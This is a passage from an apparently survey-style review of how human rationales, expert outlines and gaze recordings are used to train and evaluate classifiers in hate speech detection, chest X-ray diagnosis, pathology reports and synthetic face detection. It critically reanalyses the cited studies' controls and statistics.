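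Eilertsen and colleagues also had two researchers review the 597 test posts on which the model disagreed with the majority label. The reviewers judged 335 of the labels problematic, and excluding those posts raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%. Since the reviewers examined only the model's apparent errors, removing posts could only help its score. Eilertsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cases may be legitimate disagreements, in which case the review replaced the views of three annotators with those of two researchers.

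### Random rationales that may not be random

Muscato and colleagues used the training method of Eilertsen and colleagues to compare ways of merging rationales. The soft versions use soft rationales and also replace the majority label with the proportions of annotators who chose each label. "Overlap" here is the stricter F1 score, for whole passages. "Distance" measures how far the model's probabilities are from the annotators' votes, and is zero if they are the same.

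| Rationales | HateXplain: accuracy | Overlap | Distance | Portuguese: accuracy | Overlap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.180 | 0.904 | 0.716 | 0.061 |
| Union | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.124 | 0.897 | 0.321 | 0.063 |
| Random | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.131 | 0.904 | 0.373 | 0.061 |
| Soft, cross-entropy loss | 0.687 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.896 | 0.105 | 0.049 |
| Soft, KL loss | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.120 | 0.909 | 0.429 | 0.048 |

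On the Portuguese data, random rationales gave the same accuracy as majority rationales but only about half the overlap with human marks. That looks like clear evidence that plausibility can change while accuracy stays the same. It is weaker evidence on whether human marks are useful, because they had not improved on the 0.903 that Eilertsen and colleagues had already reached on the same data without rationales.

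On HateXplain, accuracy fell from 0.696 to 0.659 with random rationales, or by about 71 test posts. Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, but over five seeds Eilertsen and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.007 for the version with majority rationales, so a fall of 0.037 is unlikely to be chance alone. Muscato and colleagues' single run without rationales scored 0.684, so random marks seem to have lowered accuracy more than human marks raised it. The union, made up entirely of human marks, also did worse than no rationales.

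Muscato and colleagues also define the random condition only as "tokens randomly sampled" and don't specify whether they drew the words from the whole post or from those that annotators had marked. On HateXplain, the model trained on random rationales overlapped with human marks more than any other version in the table. On the Portuguese data, it overlapped more than the model trained on the union. Neither result makes sense if the random words came from anywhere in the post, because such words wouldn't teach a model what humans mark. They more likely came from the annotators' marks. If so, the condition tests the effect of dropping some human marks and is not a random-evidence control.

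The experiment with majority rationales was probably not rerun alongside the others, which also weakens the comparison. Its overlap and faithfulness figures are identical to the five-seed averages that Eilertsen and colleagues had already published. The majority rule they describe keeps every word marked by at least half of the annotators. With two annotators, this is the same as the union, yet the overlap was 0.716 for the majority rule and 0.321 for the union. Either the rule was different in practice or something besides the rationales changed between the runs.

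Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer rationales capture human variation better. The distances for HateXplain fit this, but random rationales with ordinary majority labels produced about four fifths of the improvement. On the Portuguese data, only the versions with soft labels came closer to the annotators' votes. Union and random rationales made no difference there, so the improvement probably came from the soft labels. The choice of loss also matters, since overlap on the Portuguese data is 0.105 for one soft version and 0.429 for the other.

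### Whose rationales models match

If people disagree because they see things differently, a model trained on their pooled marks may reflect some groups' views more than others'. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) examines differences between groups in two sentiment datasets and one of common-sense questions. It does not cover hate speech, where the differences might be larger.

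Their 744 annotators formed six equal groups by ethnicity (Black, Latino or White) and age (under 36 or over 37). Each annotator labeled about ten texts and highlighted the supporting words. Every text received one annotation from each group. To avoid confusing different labels with different reasons, the researchers compared rationales only for the 522 texts that all six groups labeled the same way.

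Young Black annotators' rationales matched other groups' rationales the least, especially on sentiment. But each text had only one annotator per group, so we can't check whether two young Black annotators would agree with each other more than with people from other groups. This makes it hard to tell group differences from ordinary differences between individuals.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the human rationales with explanations from 16 language models, none of them trained on rationales. The average overlap F1 was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. On the stricter passage score, the average was 0.24 and the gap was 0.081. On sentiment, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group, except on SST-2, the film-review snippets, where they matched young White annotators better than older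 White annotators. There were no large differences on the common-sense questions.

These scores don't correct for chance, which matters because the groups marked different amounts of text. If a person and a model each highlight a random share p of the words, their expected F1 is about p. Annotators marked roughly 30% of the words, so an average F1 of 0.29 is about what random highlighting would achieve. The shares for the two sentiment datasets were:

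| Group | DynaSent, older | DynaSent, younger | SST-2, older | SST-2, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.1% | 25.1% |
| Latino | 31.5% | 29.8% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
| White | 34.7% | 29.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% |

In all six comparisons between older and younger annotators, including the exception for White annotators on SST-2, the models better matched the group that had marked more words. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues set the number of words in each model explanation to the group's average, which gives groups that mark more words a higher score by chance. On SST-2, the group averages ranged from 25.1% to 32.7% of words, and that difference alone would produce a score gap of about 0.076.

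Finding the pattern in 16 models adds little evidence, because the researchers scored every model against the same human marks. The study shows that researchers should ask whose rationales a model matches, but its effect sizes are weak evidence that models share older or White annotators' reasons. A fairer test would repeat the analysis with a chance-corrected score and several people per group.

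### One rule or many views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to handle disagreement. In prescriptive annotation, researchers give annotators detailed rules and ask them to set their own opinions aside. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask for those opinions and keep them all.

In one experiment, 60 people labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Twenty said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.20. Another 20 followed detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The remaining 20 had only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, so the definition alone did not improve agreement.

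The case for rules is strongest when a platform uses a model to remove posts. Users can reasonably expect the platform to treat similar posts alike, and they can read and dispute a written policy. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends basing such rules on local law. When annotators work from rules, disagreement is also a useful sign that someone has misapplied them or that they are unclear. In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) had two annotators mark the words that expressed moral judgments in Portuguese tweets. Agreement on the rationales improved after one round of discussion, which cleared up some misunderstandings of the task, so at least some of the original disagreement was error.

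Rules could also settle whether annotators should mark the name of a group as part of a rationale. In the sentence about the fence, "villagers" is part of the evidence, since calling one person lazy isn't an attack on a group. But a model that learns to rely on the word may start flagging harmless posts about villagers. Without a rule, some annotators will mark the name and others won't, so the training target will depend on who annotated the post.

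High agreement shows only that people applied the same rule, and a mistaken rule biases all their judgments in the same way. Röttger and colleagues also warn that rules written without the people they affect may ignore minority views, and that some personal bias remains even with explicit guidance.

The argument for keeping every annotator's judgments is that a majority vote can hide the views of the people whose views matter most. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If most annotators share that tendency, a majority vote treats their rating as correct, and their highlights become the evidence for it. Keeping the individual judgments shows the disagreement and lets developers decide later whose view a model should follow. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) suggests that such data could train a system to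 estimate how many people would consider a message hateful.

This takes far more annotators than HateXplain's three per post. If half the population would mark a word, three people will all make the same choice a quarter of the time, and the share who mark it will have a standard error of 0.29. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes 100 people per post. Averaging also loses the connection between each person's label and the words they marked. In the post about immigration, a soft rationale gives "idiot" a weight of 0.33 but doesn't record that the person who marked it was the one who called the post offensive.

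Even researchers who recruit annotators for their different perspectives may not use all of those perspectives. For *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) had two experts with diverse backgrounds mark the moral reasons in the comments from HateBRXplain, but trained models only on the first expert's marks. The F1 score for detecting hate speech rose from 0.903 to 0.911, a gain the size of the standard deviation between training runs that Eilertsen and colleagues found on these comments.

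Whether annotators should apply rules or give their own opinions should depend on what the label means. If it means "breaks this platform's policy", the policy determines what counts as evidence, and trained annotators can be wrong about it. If it means "people would find this hateful", people's reactions determine the label, and dissenting judgments are part of the data. HateXplain suits neither purpose well, because its screening and definitions pushed annotators towards a common standard without producing much agreement, and it has too few annotators per post to measure the range of opinion.

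## Marks made by medical experts

When two radiologists disagree about which part of a lung is diseased, at least one of them is probably wrong. People can disagree about hate speech without either being wrong, so medical images are a clearer test of whether expertise makes judgments of evidence reliable.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists, certified in Vietnam, outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Both groups knew which findings were present, so they could disagree only about location. Saporta and colleagues measured overlap as the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. The highest average overlap was 0.72, for enlarged hearts. Two outlines of equal size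 with that overlap would each cover about 84% of the other.

The single points give a more lenient test. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) lists how often the points fell inside the first group's outlines. The rate averaged 81%, and ranged from 100% for pneumothorax (air around the lung) to 51% for consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung). Saporta and colleagues also tested networks that had learned only from labels. On average, the best network's heat maps overlapped with the first group's outlines 27% less than the second group's outlines did, but for consolidation they overlapped 56% more. Saporta and colleagues suggest that radiologists use discretion in drawing the edges of a finding, and that institutions and countries teach them to recognise findings differently.

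In ordinary practice, a radiologist also has to decide whether there is a finding at all. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), five chest specialists read the same 59 X-rays and drew an ellipse around each abnormality. They then discussed the cases that had lowered agreement most, received written instructions and read another 50 X-rays. Kappa measures agreement on whether a finding is present, and overlap compares ellipses only between radiologists who both reported the finding.

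| Finding | Kappa, first round | Kappa, second round | Overlap, first round | Overlap, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consolidation | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Even when two specialists both saw consolidation, their ellipses covered only about half of each other. The discussion and instructions did not consistently improve kappa, although most of the changes are small enough to be chance. Detailed rules had helped much more in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, since rules can define what counts as hateful but not whether a faint shadow is fluid.

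### What radiologists' gaze records

Drawing ellipses takes experts' time, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also tracked the radiologists' eyes while they dictated their reports. If gaze showed where the abnormalities were, hospitals could collect evidence judgments during routine work. The gaze maps had a correlation of 0.380 with the ellipses the same radiologists drew afterwards. But the average gaze over all the X-rays, adjusted for the position of the lungs and heart, had a correlation of 0.326 with those ellipses. Most of the match therefore comes from where radiologists look on any chest X-ray.

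Gaze recordings, such as those of Sarch and colleagues, include places that the viewer looks at and then rejects, whereas an outline shows only the viewer's conclusion. Radiologists check healthy regions, compare one lung with the other, and look at suspicious spots that turn out to be harmless.

The dictation helps separate these from the evidence. Radiologists were most likely to be looking inside an ellipse about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned the abnormality. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* builds on this by testing different time windows around each mention, counting only the gaze within the window as evidence for that finding.

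How closely radiologists' gaze agrees depends heavily on the measure. *Seeing through experts' eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared five radiologists on 41 X-rays and reports an average similarity above 0.90 between their attention maps. In the preprint, *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), the correlations between their gaze paths are 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. The higher figure is a cosine similarity, which does not subtract each map's average, so any two maps concentrated on the middle of the chest will score well. For example, two round blobs of equal size have a cosine similarity of 0.90 when their centres are 0.65 standard deviations apart.

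### Better generalisation without better attribution

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested a common assumption about medical marks in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. The assumption is that a network which generalises badly is relying on the wrong part of the image, and that moving its attribution onto the right part will fix this. A network's attribution is how much each part of the image contributes to its output, according to an explanation method.

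They set up three tests, each with a shortcut that reversed between training and testing:

- **Crosses.** The network had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. A small box in a bottom corner gave away the answer in training, but the corners were swapped in the test. The masks marked the crosses.
- **Hospital.** The network had to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest. In the test, 90% came from the other collection. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier networks had relied on patients' shoulders.
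- **View.** The network had to detect pneumonia in X-rays taken from the front or the back. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and in the test 90% had the other. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

Only the last test uses marks that show where the evidence is in each patient's X-ray. The circle in the hospital test shows where the researchers thought the shortcut was.

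Viviano and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-18, in six ways. The baseline used no masks. "Masked" training scrambled the pixels outside the mask and showed the network only these altered images. A new method, ActDiff, used both versions and minimised

L = L_task + λ ‖ o(x_masked) − o(x) ‖

where o(x) is the network's internal summary of image x. This penalises the network if scrambling the background changes its summary. The adversarial method had a similar aim: a second network tried to tell from the summary whether the image was scrambled, and the first learned to prevent this.

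The other two methods penalise input gradients outside the mask. One was the *Right for the Right Reasons* penalty of Ross and colleagues (RRR). The other, GradMask, applies to the difference between the scores ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ of the two classes. With M equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, its penalty is

λ ‖ (1 − M) · ∂|ŷ₀ − ŷ₁|/∂x ‖

The results on the crosses fit the common assumption well. The baseline relied on the box and misclassified the test pictures. All five other methods prevented this, although RRR and GradMask were unstable. Across training runs, networks whose attribution overlapped more with the crosses also classified better.

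The X-ray results were different. In the table, AUC is the probability that the network gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. "Overlap" compares the mask with the same-sized area with the highest attribution. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Hospital: AUC | Overlap | AUC without the shortcut | View: AUC | Overlap | AUC without the shortcut |
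|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Several methods generalised better when the shortcut reversed, but their gains did not match how much their attribution had moved onto the marked region. In the view test, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap with the experts' boxes fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had one of the highest overlaps but did no better than guessing. Across the six pairs of average AUC and overlap in the table, the correlation is about 0.5 in the hospital test and −0.1 in the view test, but six points are too few to show much. Viviano and colleagues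 compared all the individual runs and found no positive relationship in either X-ray test.

When training and test data had no such shortcut, the masks rarely improved performance and often reduced it. ActDiff's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.63 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. The two-input example showed the same trade-off, where a penalty that protects against a reversed shortcut also lowers accuracy when the shortcut doesn't reverse.

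The marks may also explain less of the gains than they appear to. Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation data with the same reversal as the test data, which a hospital could do only if it already had labelled X-rays showing the new pattern. They also left out a comparison with hiding random regions during training, because random hiding gives no control over what the network learns. That comparison would have shown how much of the improvement came simply from hiding parts of the input, which accounted for part of the gain in Ying and colleagues' experiments. The gains of 0.03 to 0.07 in the hospital test are also small compared with the variation between runs.

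### Causes that have no location

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. Contrast and brightness, for example, can affect the whole image. Suppose that one hospital's machine adds a small amount c to every pixel's brightness, and that each pixel also varies at random with standard deviation σ. A network that averages m independent pixels can estimate c with an error of σ/√m. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a box covering 5% of the area contains about 2,500 pixels, so averaging over the box makes the error about 50 times smaller than using a single pixel.

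The network can therefore recognise the hospital from inside the box and use it to guess the diagnosis. Even if its attribution matched the expert's box perfectly, the network would still fail when the link between hospital and disease changed. Neighbouring pixels in real X-rays are not independent, which makes the estimate less precise, but the problem remains. Scrambling the background doesn't help either, because it moves the pixels without changing their values.

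The same limit appeared with the coloured digits, where colour and shape occupied the same pixels. Attribution maps also have trouble revealing such causes. Wienholt and colleagues built a network that classifies each patch of an X-ray separately and averages the results, so its maps show exactly how much each patch contributed. They point out that contrast or a manufacturer's image processing would affect all patches alike, so the map could not identify either as the source.

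Masks are more promising against local shortcuts. Wienholt and colleagues' network wrongly detected a pneumothorax in one X-ray, and the map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. A mask that excluded the tube would directly target this shortcut.

Viviano and colleagues also observed the opposite mismatch, in which a network generalised better but its attribution stayed outside the mask. They think this happens because patterns a network learns inside the mask can resemble patterns elsewhere in the image. The network responds to both, even if it learned a valid sign of disease.

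Another reason for caution, from Saporta and colleagues, is that attribution may miss the marked region because of a fault in either the network or the explanation method. Viviano and colleagues tried three explanation methods, so a single faulty one is less likely to have produced their result, but all three could be misleading.

An expert's mark may also indicate something other than the evidence. Wienholt and colleagues note that radiologists usually outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while networks rely on the edges that best distinguish it from a normal one. The edges are good evidence because they show the heart's size. An outline marks where an abnormality is, but training a model to rely on everything inside it treats the whole area as evidence of the abnormality.

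### Training on radiologists' gaze

*GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of gaze as a training target, tests whether combining gaze from several experts helps. It used recordings of five radiologists and three residents who had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. For each reading, the researchers blacked out the parts of the X-ray that the reader had not looked at. They trained networks on these images, then replaced the final classifying layer and trained only the new layer on complete X-rays.

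The networks rated lung disease on a four-point scale. Kittisut and colleagues tested them on a separate collection of 2,897 X-rays, using seven architectures with ten runs each. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the four grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

| Source of gaze | Blacked-out images | Gain in macro F1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 680–720 | 1.87 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | 5.85 |
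| Five radiologists | 3,565 | 5.39 |
| Four radiologists and one resident | 3,541 | 5.33 |
| All eight | 5,685 | 7.47 |

The gains were statistically significant for all four panels but not for single readers. Seniority made no obvious difference. Researchers have also compared the eye movements of experts and novices in iris inspection, but the residents here were already trained doctors.

Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that larger panels also supplied more training images. Each version of an X-ray hides different regions, so the networks may have benefited from practice with incomplete images, regardless of where the readers looked. Using one reading per X-ray from each of the eight readers would give 640 images, about as many as a single reader provides. This would show whether larger panels helped because they had more readers or because they supplied more images.

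The study's 910 models cover a baseline without gaze, eight single-reader versions and four panels, each run ten times on each of seven architectures. None of the models was trained with random masks, so some or all of the gains could be unrelated to where the experts looked. Two readers' visible areas overlapped by 0.411, compared with about 0.11 for random masks of the same size, but general habits such as looking at the lungs would produce much of that overlap. The recordings also include readings with AI assistance, during which readers looked at about half as much of the image. Training targets from those readings may partly reflect what the AI pointed out.

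Results on data from other hospitals are more encouraging, but mixed. Without further training, the networks trained with the panels improved AUC by 1.93 to 4.24 points on a public COVID-19 collection of 6,054 studies. On 1,938 X-rays from another source, no panel's networks differed significantly from the baseline, and networks trained on one reader's gaze did 1.40 points worse on average. The benefit also depended on the architecture. On the original test, four of the five convolutional networks gained between 10.4 and 14.8 points in macro F1 from the full panel, while one vision transformer gained almost nothing and the other got worse.

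Lee and colleagues used gaze for a broader task. They trained a vision-language model, GazeX, on more than 30,000 key frames from the REFLACX recordings, then had it write reports and answer questions about X-rays. GazeX was better than its base model at predicting where radiologists would look, with correlations of about 0.63 in both directions, compared with 0.44 and 0.37 for the base model. This gain in plausibility is a fairly direct result of the training.

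GazeX also missed 27% of the findings that most of the five radiologists reported, while the radiologists missed 20% on average. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because each one's own report counted towards the majority. On IU X-ray, an outside collection, GazeX without further training scored higher on a measure of clinical accuracy than the models Lee and colleagues compared it with.

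Removing any of GazeX's three gaze-related training components lowered its scores. But removing a component takes away training as well as information about gaze. Training the same components on gaze from other patients' X-rays would better test whether it matters where the radiologists looked.

Earlier work often relied on a single expert. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) used the eye movements of one radiologist reading 1,083 X-rays. Because the data came from one person, as Zaidan and colleagues' highlights did, researchers cannot use them to separate the radiologist's own habits from the evidence for the diagnosis.

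### More highlights or more reports

Expert time is expensive, so it matters whether marking evidence is the best use of it. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, using pathology reports. A model had to identify which of 69 sites a patient's cancer had started in. Specialists had highlighted the supporting words while checking an automated system's diagnoses. The highlights averaged 14 words, or about 4% of a report.

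Metzner and colleagues added each rationale to the training set as a short document with the same label as its report. Using the highlights as word-level labels or to guide attention had worked less well in preliminary tests. They also trained on an equal number of additional labelled reports. The phrase model in the table has an extra component for finding important phrases.

| Added to 87,252 reports | Basic model: accuracy | Macro F1 | Phrase model: accuracy | Macro F1 |
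|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| Only rationales with sufficiency above 0.2 | 89.0% | 0.586 | 90.4% | 0.620 |
| Only rationales with sufficiency above 0.817 | 88.8% | 0.580 | 90.4% | 0.610 |
| 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

The extra reports gave the best results on every measure. On the 22,012 test reports, the basic model got about 66 more answers right with all the rationales added, and nearly 400 more with the extra reports. Small numbers of rationales had erratic effects. For kidney cancer, the basic model's F1 score was 0.521 without rationales, 0.554 when the researchers added 500 from common cancer sites, and 0.432 when they added 1,000. Selecting rationales by sufficiency did not reliably solve the problem.

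The gains are modest partly because the rest of the report usually contains enough evidence too. A phrase model trained on reports with the highlighted words removed was still 90.0% accurate, the same as with full reports. But its macro F1 fell from 0.597 to 0.579, so the highlights may matter more for rare cancers. Training on more reports also made the model's word-level attention overlap with the experts' highlights about as much as training on the highlights did.

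If gains were proportional to the number of examples, these figures would mean that a rationale improves accuracy about a sixth as much as a new labelled report for the basic model, and half as much for the phrase model. Even these estimates may be too high, because the first few thousand extra reports probably help more than later ones. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators typically took about as long to mark a film review as to label it. At that rate, labelling more pathology reports would be a better use of annotators' time.

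Collecting rationales makes more sense if an expert is already reading the report to make or check a diagnosis, because highlighting a phrase then adds little work. Metzner and colleagues agree with Zaidan and colleagues that collecting labels and rationales together gives the most benefit for the effort. Rationales may also be worthwhile when there are no more reports to label, as can happen with rare cancers. Because the test reports came from the same three cancer registries as the training reports, the experiment doesn't show whether rationales would help more at an unfamiliar hospital.

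Training on gaze should also be compared with training on more labeled X-rays. The full panel in Kittisut and colleagues' study provided 5,685 readings of just 80 X-rays. The study reused existing recordings, but with the same number of readings, a team starting from scratch could have three experts label each of 1,895 new X-rays. Unless gaze training outperforms training on those additional X-rays, the experts' time is better spent on labels.

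## Marked regions for detecting synthetic faces and fake irises

More labels can't replace marked regions if the test will include images that nobody can label yet. This is usually the case in synthetic face detection, because a training set can include a million labelled fakes from today's generators but none from next year's. In *Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning* (2026), every detector in the comparison did worse on images from FLUX.2, a generator absent from the training data.

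In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) used human marks to try to improve detection of unfamiliar fakes. They showed 363 online workers pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, and asked them to say which was which and highlight the regions that supported their choice. Half of the 1,000 synthetic faces came from SREFI, which blends pieces of real faces, and half from StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates whole faces. Boyd and colleagues kept only the highlights from correct answers and averaged them for each image, which left maps for 919 real and 902 synthetic faces, with about four people's marks per image.

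The last convolutional layer of a network produces feature maps f₁ to f_N, which record where in a coarse grid each of N patterns occurs. The network multiplies these by the weights w₁ to w_N to score a class, so the same weights show how much each cell of the grid contributes:

s(model) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N

This is the class activation map. With pₖ as the probability that the network gives to the right answer for image k, CYBORG minimises the average over images of

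(1 − α) ‖sₖ(human) − sₖ(model)‖² − α log pₖ

with α = 0.5. Both maps are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The test set had 100,000 real photographs and 100,000 faces from each of six generators. The table shows AUC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing, averaged over four network architectures, each trained ten times:

| Generator | Labels only | Labels and human maps | Seven times as many labelled images |
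|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| ProGAN | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| StyleGAN | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| StyleGAN3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Boyd and colleagues describe all six generators as unseen, but StyleGAN2 also supplied training images, and StyleGAN2-ADA is closely related to it. Extra labelled images helped only on these two. Human maps helped on all six, though the gain on StarGANv2 was small and the networks still did no better than guessing there.

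### Why ordinary training does so badly

The training data contain a likely shortcut. The real training photographs came from a research collection of frontal portraits, while StyleGAN2 was trained on a collection of Flickr photographs. A face in the training data that resembles a Flickr photograph is therefore always fake. In the test, however, 70% of the real photographs come from that Flickr collection. Boyd and colleagues did not check whether their networks used this shortcut, but it would explain why the networks barely beat chance. More images from the same sources would strengthen the shortcut, which fits the fall to 0.35 on StarGANv2, a generator trained on celebrity portraits.

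The training set is also tiny, at 1,821 images. The networks soon classify nearly all of them correctly, and after that the labels provide little further training signal. ClickMe's maps, by contrast, supplemented the labels for all of ImageNet. Boyd and colleagues chose when to stop training using images from the same sources as the training set, so the gains on other generators don't come from tuning on the test data. Some gains on VQA-CP may have come from such tuning.

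A follow-up, *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024), measured how many more labelled images a model trained without human maps needed to match one trained with them. For faces, even ten times as many were not enough. For fake irises, it took 2.4 to 2.6 times as many, and for chest X-rays, where the maps came from radiologists' gaze, 5.3 to 6.1 times. The face result is the most striking because synthetic faces take almost no time to label, so annotation time isn't the constraint it was with film reviews and pathology reports.

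### Marks from people who can barely do the task

The workers in the 2021 study picked correctly 69.2% of the time. People in an earlier experiment with the same design but no highlighting did no better than chance, so Boyd and colleagues think that having to highlight evidence made their workers more accurate. However, the two groups were different people, and the workers who highlighted evidence also spent longer on each pair.

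In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well 524 people could detect fake faces, including faces from newer generators. Before any training, people judged about 57% of single images correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, and 62% when shown a real and a fake face side by side. They did much better with images from GPT-5 (75% to 82%) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (88% to 89%). StyleGAN2, which supplied many of CYBORG's marked faces, was the hardest of the five generators for people to detect.

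Keeping only marks from correct answers improves the marks, but many of those left can still come from lucky guesses. Suppose that people either know the answer or guess between the two faces. If a share d know, accuracy is d + (1 − d)/2, so an accuracy of 69.2% means that d is about 38%. People who knew would then account for 0.384/0.692, or 55%, of the correct answers, and lucky guesses would account for the other 45%.

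The marks also don't seem to point to the most visible faults. The average human map for faces concentrates on the eyes, nose and mouth. When Guo and colleagues had annotators examine 100 StyleGAN2 images closely, they found no malformed pupils. The common faults were mismatched earrings and glasses, hair that merged into skin, and strange backgrounds. A worker who guesses may mark the eyes because that is where people look in a face.

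Such marks can still be useful if the main danger is that the network learns a shortcut from the background or the style of the photograph. Annotators can prevent that just by marking the face, even if they don't know what is wrong with it.

### Testing what the maps contribute

Boyd and colleagues ran controls in 2024 that make it possible to separate these explanations. They replaced the human maps with random noise, with inverted maps, with a blob in the centre of the image, and with outlines that software had drawn around the whole face, the iris or the lungs. For faces, they also had software mark the individual features that people favour, such as the eyes and mouth. The table shows AUC averaged over three architectures:

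| Map used in training | Faces | Irises | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.881 | 0.735 |
| Random noise | 0.611 | 0.888 | 0.716 |
| Inverted human map | 0.559 | 0.825 | 0.498 |
| Central blob | 0.729 | 0.863 | 0.734 |
| Outline by software | 0.587 | 0.897 | 0.741 |
| Facial features by software | 0.661 | – | – |
| Human map | 0.696 | 0.922 | 0.757 |

On faces, random noise gave almost half as much gain as human maps. Boyd and colleagues write that inverted maps did worse than no maps in every task, but on faces this was true for only one of the three architectures. General regularisation therefore accounts for a good part of the result, as random regions did in question answering.

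The central blob did better than the human maps on all three architectures. Boyd and colleagues explain that they had aligned and cropped the faces, so a blob in the middle covers the same features that people mark on average. This is probably right, and since a single fixed map was enough, the face results provide no evidence that people's judgments about individual images were useful. This also answers the puzzle about weak judges, because a target that contains no judgment of any particular face works at least as well as their maps. Keeping the network off the background can't fully explain the improvement, because the outline of the whole face gave only a third of the human maps' gain. Concentrating on the inner face seems to matter too.

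Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023), in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, studied how concentrated a model's focus is, separately from where it falls. They rescaled each activation map so that its cells sᵢ add up to 1 and computed its entropy, H = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ. A map spread evenly over n cells has an entropy of log n. Ordinary training gave an average entropy of 3.65, equivalent to an even spread over 38 of the grid's 49 cells. CYBORG reduced this to 3.30, or 27 cells, and the human maps themselves have an entropy of about 3.0, or 20 cells. Piland and colleagues then trained networks to produce low-entropy maps without using the locations of any marks, and this improved detection of faces from unfamiliar generators. Pushing entropy as low as possible caused overfitting. The best results came from combining a milder penalty with the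 human maps, so the location of the focus matters as well as its concentration.

The iris results are better evidence that the marks themselves help. Human maps beat every substitute on all three architectures, and noise gave less than a fifth of their gain. Networks trained with the central blob did worse than those trained with no map, because the evidence for a fake iris can be almost anywhere in the image. The ordering was similar for X-rays, although the gain was small. An earlier method, in *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021), used the same iris marks to blur whatever people had left unmarked. It averaged 0.888 in the 2024 comparison, no better than the new loss with random noise, so the benefit of good marks also depends on how training uses them.

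Boyd and colleagues don't report a training run with shuffled human maps, which would be a stricter control than random noise. They tuned the loss and its weight for the human maps and the software outlines, but don't mention doing so for the noise, inverted maps or blob.

### Supervising the map for the wrong class

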